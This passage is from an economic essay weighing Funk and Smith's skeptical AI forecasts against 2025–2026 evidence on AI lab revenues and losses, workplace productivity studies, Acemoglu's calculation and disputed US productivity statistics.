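Funk and Smith's forecast had looked much better a year earlier. In the third quarter of 2025 the two laboratories together took in a little over $5 billion, while a $47 billion year for the industry averages about $12 billion a quarter. Other AI companies could have made up the difference. Most of the unexpected revenue came in 2026, mainly from Anthropic, whose quarterly revenue grew twelvefold in a year.

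By Funk's reasoning, this is a sign that AI is useful, and productivity gains could follow. But the revenue is still small compared with the consultancies' forecasts. Suppose customers get five dollars of benefit from every dollar they pay, which is generous. Revenue of $77 billion would then mean $385 billion in benefits worldwide, about 2.5% of the $15.7 trillion that PwC forecast for 2030. Revenue would have to keep growing very fast for the rest of the decade to support a forecast like PwC's.

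### The abilities of the models

In their May 2025 article, Funk and Smith also based their argument on AI's weaknesses, citing unreliable answers and scores below 5% on olympiad problems. The scores match a test that researchers at ETH Zurich ran on the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students that asks for full proofs. By the time the article appeared, the same researchers had already given a newer model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, about 25%. Two months later, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each reported that a model had solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. By late 2026, school olympiads were no longer a serious test of the best models.

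The article was also too pessimistic about programming. Funk and Smith cited IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, who did not expect AI to replace programmers any time soon, and Microsoft researchers who had found that programmers spend most of their time debugging, which language models did badly. Krishna may still be right about replacement. But the venture capital firm Northzone, writing in Fortune (2026), says coding tools such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex can do hours of human work on their own. It estimates that AI applications bring in $150 billion to $200 billion in annualised revenue, 20–30% of it from coding. Coding alone would then bring in $30 billion to $60 billion, at least about as much as Funk and Smith thought all of AI was earning in 2025. Northzone invests in such companies, and its estimate is rough. The estimate also seems to include the laboratories' own coding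 tools, so it can't be added to the $77 billion.

Other parts of the article have held up better. Models still give wrong answers, sometimes very confidently. Funk and Smith were also right that the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton was wrong in 2016, when he said that deep learning would outperform radiologists within five years and that medical schools should stop training them. They note that the number of American radiologists has grown since. Hinton expected progress too soon, while Funk and Smith expected too little of it in 2025, but both forecasts extrapolated from how AI was performing at the time.

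### Losses, and Funk's view in 2026

The growth in revenue did not change Funk's mind. In *This year's Super Bowl ads*, again for MarketWatch, Funk and Smith (2026) predicted in February that the AI bubble was about to burst. They wrote that generative AI was the fastest-growing technology ever by number of users, but added, "We prefer to count profits." Funk had already used profitability as a standard in 2019, and he and Smith had been telling investors since 2023 to look past revenue. But this preference is somewhat at odds with the May 2025 article, where revenue was supposed to be the early sign.

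Revenue is weaker evidence that a product is useful when the company sells it below cost. Funk and Smith claimed that language models were not useful or reliable enough for customers to pay the full cost, so that "the more customers these companies have, the more money they lose."

OpenAI's accounts fit this description fairly well. In the third quarter of 2026 it had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion on $10 billion of revenue, excluding $2.6 billion of pay in shares, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026). Including that pay, OpenAI lost about $1.35 for every dollar of revenue. Between the second and third quarters its revenue rose by $3.3 billion and its adjusted costs by about $4.1 billion, so its adjusted loss grew even though the loss per dollar of revenue shrank. Some of the costs are for research and training future models, which don't rise automatically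 with each new customer, so these figures can't show whether OpenAI loses money on the service it sells.

Anthropic's accounts fit it badly. The company made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter, then an operating loss of $567 million in the third, or about three cents per dollar of revenue. Nolan reports that Anthropic blamed the loss mainly on computing power bought under expensive short-term contracts, and also cited a $2 billion charge for matching employees' donations. Its net loss for the third quarter was $23.3 billion, but most of that was an accounting charge on convertible notes, which had risen in value. In 2025 Anthropic had lost $1.76 for every dollar of revenue, by Bernstein and Cummings' calculation. Over the following months it gained a great many customers, and its losses nearly vanished relative to sales. This shows that selling language models doesn't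 have to produce heavy losses, but one or two quarters near break-even don't prove that the business is sound, especially as Anthropic has committed $895 billion to future spending, mostly on computing.

Funk's most recent article on the subject seems to be *AI Startups are Measuring their Revenues in Likely Fraudulent Ways*, published by Mind Matters in May 2026. He still describes the industry as having "huge losses and small revenues", in the same quarter that Anthropic earned $11.6 billion and made an operating profit. He mainly criticises annualised revenue, arguing that a startup can multiply one good month by twelve or count a free trial as if the customer were already paying. He also objects to circular financing, in which a chip maker such as Nvidia invests in an AI company that then spends the money on Nvidia's chips. He raises a similar objection to joint ventures in which OpenAI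 puts in about $1.5 billion while companies owned by its private equity partners receive about $4 billion to buy OpenAI's software.

Funk had reason to distrust annualised revenue. *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026) reports that in October OpenAI gave a figure $20 billion lower than the one it had given investors a month before. But the $77 billion estimate uses quarterly revenue, which avoids that problem. Circular deals with chip makers inflate the chip makers' sales more than the laboratories'. The joint ventures could inflate OpenAI's sales, but subtracting the whole $4 billion would still leave the total well above $64 billion. Funk gives reasons for suspicion, but none shows that OpenAI's or Anthropic's reported quarterly revenue is false.

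Funk may yet be right that AI is a bubble. Bernstein and Cummings think so too. They found that OpenAI and Anthropic lost more than five times as much per dollar of revenue in 2025 as Amazon did in 1999, and they doubt that revenue can grow fast enough to pay for the data centres. But they also expect AI to eventually produce trillions of dollars in profits for somebody. A bubble is a mistake about how much investors will earn and how soon, and it can form around a technology that works. The dot-com crash of 2000 to 2002 fell in the middle of the American productivity revival of 1995–2004, so a crash in AI shares would be weak evidence for Funk's older claim that the productivity gains will be gradual.

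## 2023 to 2026: workplace studies and national productivity figures

In November 2023, a year after ChatGPT came out, Funk restated his case in *Productivity Increase Will Take Time in the Age of AI*, an article for Mind Matters. He was optimistic about AI in the long run but expected the gains to take time. He thought economists were wrong to focus on single tasks, such as writing an email or a report, because a company's productivity depends more on processes, the full sequences of tasks that give customers something useful. ChatGPT may halve the time it takes to write a report, but someone still has to read it, and the report is of little use if the reader learns nothing from it.

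Suppose a project takes ten weeks, two for writing plans and eight for testing them. If AI halves the writing time, the project takes nine weeks and the team can finish 11% more projects a year. But if all the testing depends on one machine that already runs day and night, the team finishes no more projects, because the extra plans have to wait for the machine.

Funk thought programming might benefit most from generative AI, but he applied the same reasoning to it. He argued that how well the parts of a program fit together matters more to a company than how quickly each part is written. He also cited managers who feared that making code easier to produce would leave them with more and more software to maintain.

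### Call-centre agents and consultants

Funk discussed two workplace studies. In the first, Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond followed about 5,000 customer-service agents, most of them in the Philippines, who answered questions about business software. Their employer introduced an AI assistant in stages, so the economists could compare agents who had it with agents who did not yet have it. The assistant suggested replies during each chat, which agents could use or ignore. Agents with the assistant resolved 14% more issues per hour. The increase was about a third for the least experienced agents and almost zero for the most experienced.

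Funk argued that because the gains went mostly to less skilled workers, the study doesn't show that American workers, and knowledge workers in particular, would benefit. This argument is weak for Americans in general, since the United States also has plenty of novices and call centres. It is stronger for knowledge workers, because the assistant had learned from past chats what the best agents did and passed it on to beginners, so experts had little to gain. Later in the same article, though, Funk held up the study as a model for others, because a problem counts as solved only if the customer thinks so. His second judgement is better, since resolving a customer's problem is close to a whole process, and AI sped it up.

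The second study came from Harvard, Wharton and the Boston Consulting Group. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave 758 of the firm's consultants realistic assignments and randomly chose who could use GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. About half of the consultants developed ideas for a new product. Among them, those with GPT-4 completed 12% more tasks, worked 25% faster and produced work that graders rated about 40% better. The other 373 used figures and interviews to analyse a business problem, which the researchers had chosen because GPT-4 tended to get it wrong. On this assignment, consultants with GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer.

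Funk objected that faster consultants may not make their clients any more productive. As evidence, he noted that strategy consulting had grown rapidly for fifty years while national productivity growth slowed. That comparison proves little, and Funk himself doubted that consultants had caused the slowdown. His objection is also wrong about time savings. If a consultancy produces the same report in fewer hours, its staff can spend the spare hours on something else, and output per hour rises even if the client ignores the report. The objection does apply to the 40% gain in quality, because graders scored the work and no client used it.

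Funk described how the experiment worked but not its results, though those from the second assignment would have supported his argument. A wrong recommendation can cost a client a lot, and measuring how fast consultants work doesn't account for that cost.

### Programmers, scientists and executives

In 2025 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced developers who worked on large open-source projects they knew well. METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each of 246 tasks. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, but the tasks took 19% longer with it. Afterwards, they still believed it had cut their time by 20%.

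The slowdown does not seem to have lasted. In February 2026 METR reported that, with newer tools, developers from the first trial took about 18% less time with AI and new recruits about 4% less, although both estimates were too uncertain to rule out no effect. METR thought the true gain was probably larger, because some developers held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. The first trial is still a good reason to be careful with surveys, since the developers were wrong even about whether AI had made them faster or slower.

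Codreanu and colleagues surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain for *AI in Science: Early Insights* (September 2026). On average, the scientists said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week, or about a sixth of a 40-hour week. But 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. This is roughly what we would expect from Funk's argument, because AI speeds up the early stages of research and work piles up before the slow ones. A longer backlog isn't all waste, though, because a laboratory that can test only ten ideas a year will probably learn more if it can pick them from fifty than from fifteen.

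Most companies had noticed very little effect from AI by early 2026. *Thousands of CEOs just admitted AI had no impact on employment* (Rogelberg, 2026) describes a survey of 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Nearly 90% of firms said that AI had not affected their employment or productivity over the previous three years. About two-thirds of the executives used AI, but for only about 1.5 hours a week. If AI doubled their speed then, it would save them 1.5 hours, or less than 4% of a 40-hour week. That would be hard to see in a firm's results. The executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, or about half a percent a year.

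These figures suggest that most firms had barely begun to use AI, not that they had used it widely and gained nothing. *Q1 2026*, a review of American productivity data (Fleming, 2026), cites MIT FutureTech research on the large companies in the S&P 500 share index. In 2025, half of the technology companies had built AI deeply into their business processes. Among the other companies, fewer than 6% had done so, and another 48% were running advanced pilot projects.

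Funk's distinction between tasks and processes holds up well against this evidence, but it does not imply that processes must change slowly. Brynjolfsson says he has found a small group of "power users" who automate whole chains of work with AI agents and finish in hours what used to take weeks. If many firms learn to do that, the distinction will no longer be a reason to expect small gains.

### Acemoglu's calculation

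Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, reached a similarly modest forecast in 2024 with a more formal method. The method, which he explained in Project Syndicate, uses Hulten's theorem to calculate the gain in total factor productivity. The gain equals the share of tasks that AI takes over or assists, multiplied by the average cost saving on those tasks. For example, if AI cuts costs by 10% on tasks that make up 5% of the economy, the economy as a whole saves 0.5%.

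In his paper, *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, Acemoglu took his inputs from other researchers' studies:

| Step | Figure |
|---|---|
| Share of tasks that AI could affect | 20% |
| Part of that share worth automating within ten years | 23% |
| Share of all tasks affected (20% × 23%) | 4.6% |
| Saving in labour costs on an affected task | 27% |
| Saving in total costs, as labour makes up a little over half of them | 14.4% |
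| Gain in total factor productivity over ten years (4.6% × 14.4%) | 0.66% |

That is less than 0.07% a year. Acemoglu then lowered the ten-year total to 0.53%, because he expected the remaining tasks to be harder for AI than those in the early experiments.

Funk would probably think even the 27% is too high. Acemoglu got it by averaging the 14% from the call-centre study with 40% from an experiment in which professionals wrote short documents with ChatGPT. Funk had criticised such writing studies for ignoring the reader. Using only the call-centre figure lowers the ten-year gain to about 0.34%.

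More capable AI would change three of the inputs: the share of tasks it can affect, the part of that share worth automating, and the saving on each task. The 23% used for the second input looks especially out of date, because it came from a study of computer vision, where setting up a system for each job was expensive. If the three inputs rise to 40%, 50% and 50%, AI affects 20% of all tasks and cuts their total cost by about 27%, for a gain of 5.4% over ten years, or about half a percentage point a year. Roughly doubling each input makes the result about eight times larger, so the forecast depends heavily on how good AI was in 2023. The formula also leaves out new products and scientific discoveries, which could matter more than cheaper office work.

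### American productivity in 2025 and 2026

In February 2026 Brynjolfsson wrote in the Financial Times that the AI productivity take-off was "finally visible". Ma (2026) reports in *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun* that he estimated American productivity had grown about 2.7% in 2025, compared with an average of 1.4% over the previous decade. Government statisticians had just cut their count of new jobs in 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000, while forecasters estimated that the economy had grown at an annual rate of 3.7% in the fourth quarter. Rapid growth with so few new workers implied a jump in output per worker. Brynjolfsson thought the United States was leaving the investment phase of the J-curve and entering a "harvest phase", though he said several more periods of strong growth would be needed to confirm the trend.

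The official figures were lower. In March, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity* (2026) put labour productivity growth in 2025 at 2.2%. Heavier use of capital accounted for 0.9 percentage points of this, a more skilled workforce for 0.4 and total factor productivity for 0.8 (the parts don't add up to 2.2 because of rounding). Used Car News' *Productivity Increased in Q4*, a summary of the bureau's data, reports that business output grew at an annual rate of only 1.5% in the fourth quarter. It also gives a rise of 2.5% from the fourth quarter of 2024 to the fourth quarter of 2025, which is closer to Brynjolfsson's estimate.

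| Period | Labour productivity, growth per year | Total factor productivity, growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2000–07 | 2.7% | 1.3% |
| 2007–19 | 1.5% | 0.6% |
| 2019–25 | 2.2% | 1.0% |
| 2024 | 3.0% | 1.5% |
| 2025 | 2.2% | 0.8% |

American productivity is growing faster than it did in the 2010s. But on both measures, it grew more slowly in 2025, the year Brynjolfsson picked for the take-off, than in 2024.

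In the latest release, from 5 November 2026, Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) gives annualised productivity growth of 3.6% for business outside farming, but only 0.3% for manufacturing. Quarterly rates vary a lot. The last four were 1.8%, 0.8%, 2.1% and 3.6%, and their average of about 2.1% matches the yearly rise in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*.

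Fleming was more optimistic in the spring. He calculated a trend of 2.5% for the first quarter of 2026, the strongest since the revival that ended in 2005. But his smoothing method depends heavily on the newest figures, and year-over-year growth has since dropped from 2.9% to 2.1%.

Revisions to the productivity figures are another problem. Early in 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics lowered its count of hours worked in six consecutive quarters of 2024 and 2025 and left output unchanged. This and a good fourth quarter raised average productivity growth since 2019 from 2.0% to 2.2% a year. According to the bank BMO, most private-sector economists expect generative AI to add only 0.1 to 0.3 percentage points a year. Revisions could easily hide an effect of that size.

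BMO also reports a much higher estimate from researchers at Anthropic. They first put the potential gain at 1.8 percentage points a year, then lowered it to between 1.0 and 1.2 after allowing for tasks that Claude fails to complete.

### The dispute over the cause

Syverson, one of the economists who proposed the J-curve, doubts that AI started the acceleration. In an essay for the Economic Innovation Group, a Washington research organisation, he dates it to mid-2022, when ChatGPT had not yet been released and investment in AI was still small. Americans had also been changing jobs and founding businesses at a higher rate since the pandemic. He thinks AI may well be contributing now, and that it becomes a more plausible cause the longer the acceleration lasts.

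In *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank in Washington, Philip Luck argues that US productivity rose because firms kept more workers than they needed in 2020 and 2021 and have since let the surplus go. Output per hour rises when this happens, even if nobody adopts new technology. Luck found that the industries that had kept the most surplus labour later slowed the growth of their hours the most. None of his six measures of exposure to AI predicted which industries did so, or where productivity sped up through 2024. He also cites a measure of total factor productivity that removes the effect of working staff and equipment harder, which grew just 0.07% in the year to the first quarter of 2026.

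Luck's evidence is good for the first years of the acceleration, but his explanation fits the later years less well. A firm can shed surplus workers only once, and the productivity spurt that followed the 2009 recession was over by 2011, whereas the current one has lasted about four years. Luck also writes that hours are falling, but the Bureau of Labor Statistics reports that they fell 0.1% in 2024 and rose 0.4% in 2025. His industry data end in 2024, before AI agents were widely used.

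*A New U.S. Productivity Chapter* (Çakır Melek and Miller, 2026), a bulletin from the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City, used data up to mid-2025 to rank industries by how much each added to national productivity growth. The strongest industries, making up 36% of the economy, produced all of the net gain. Industries with AI adoption ten percentage points higher tended to have productivity growth about two points a year faster. But adoption explained less than 3% of the variation in how much industries' contributions had changed since the 2010s. Manufacturing's contribution had risen more than that of the information sector, which uses far more AI.

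This fits Luck's results better than it seems to. Software and similar industries adopted AI early, but their productivity was already growing quickly before generative AI, so their high growth today is weak evidence for an effect of AI. A change in their growth would be better evidence. Syverson looked for such a change and found a positive link with AI use, but the link could be due to chance. It more than doubles in strength if he drops retail, where productivity surged with little use of AI, though he admits that leaving retail out is risky. Retail is also hard to ignore because it and farming led the growth in total factor productivity in 2024, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity for Major Industries* (2025).

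Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, looks at company accounts instead. *Top economist says AI just hasn't delivered on the productivity hype* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports his figures for July, which show that profit margins at the seven largest technology companies rose from about 15% to 25% between early 2023 and early 2026, while margins at the rest of the S&P 500 stayed near 10%. In October, Slok still saw "no signs of AI boosting productivity growth", according to Slashdot's *AI Delivers 'Zero Financial Payoff' To Most Companies, Economist Says* (2026).

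Profit margins are a poor measure of productivity, for much the same reason that startup losses were in Funk's 2019 article. If every insurer uses AI to process claims more cheaply, competition may force them all to cut prices, passing the gain to customers. Revenue per worker is a better measure, and Slok finds that it is also flat outside technology, although falling prices would hold it down too.

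### Telling Funk's view apart from the J-curve

Funk and the J-curve economists agree that gains come late because firms must first reorganize their work. Syverson cites Paul David's history of the electric motor, in which factory owners gained little when they replaced a steam engine with one large motor and left the rest of the building unchanged. The big gains came decades later, when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory around the flow of work. In Funk's terms, they had moved from improving a task to improving a process.

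Funk and proponents of the J-curve differ over what weak productivity figures mean. Funk takes small measured gains to be small real gains, and expects many more of them. On the J-curve view, the figures are too low at first and too high later, when firms benefit from improvements in their organisation that statisticians don't count as capital. Syverson and his co-authors found that the early phase can last well over a decade. A slow start is therefore consistent with both views, and another five years of slow growth would be too.

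Data on what firms are spending could separate the two views sooner. The J-curve applies only if firms are investing heavily in retraining and reorganisation. A company whose managers use a chatbot for 1.5 hours a week isn't doing that, so hidden investment can't explain its flat productivity. The J-curve is more likely to apply to the large companies with advanced pilot projects. If they rebuild their processes around AI and, several years later, are no more productive than similar companies that did not, the J-curve will be a poor explanation.

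The national figures would also differ. On Funk's view, productivity growth should stay near its present rate or edge up, as one kind of office work after another gets a little cheaper. A J-curve that ends in a boom should bring productivity growth of about 3% for years, spread across technology companies, hospitals, builders and banks. Output, which grew 2.6% in 2025, should also speed up, as it did between 1995 and 2000, when it grew about 5% a year.
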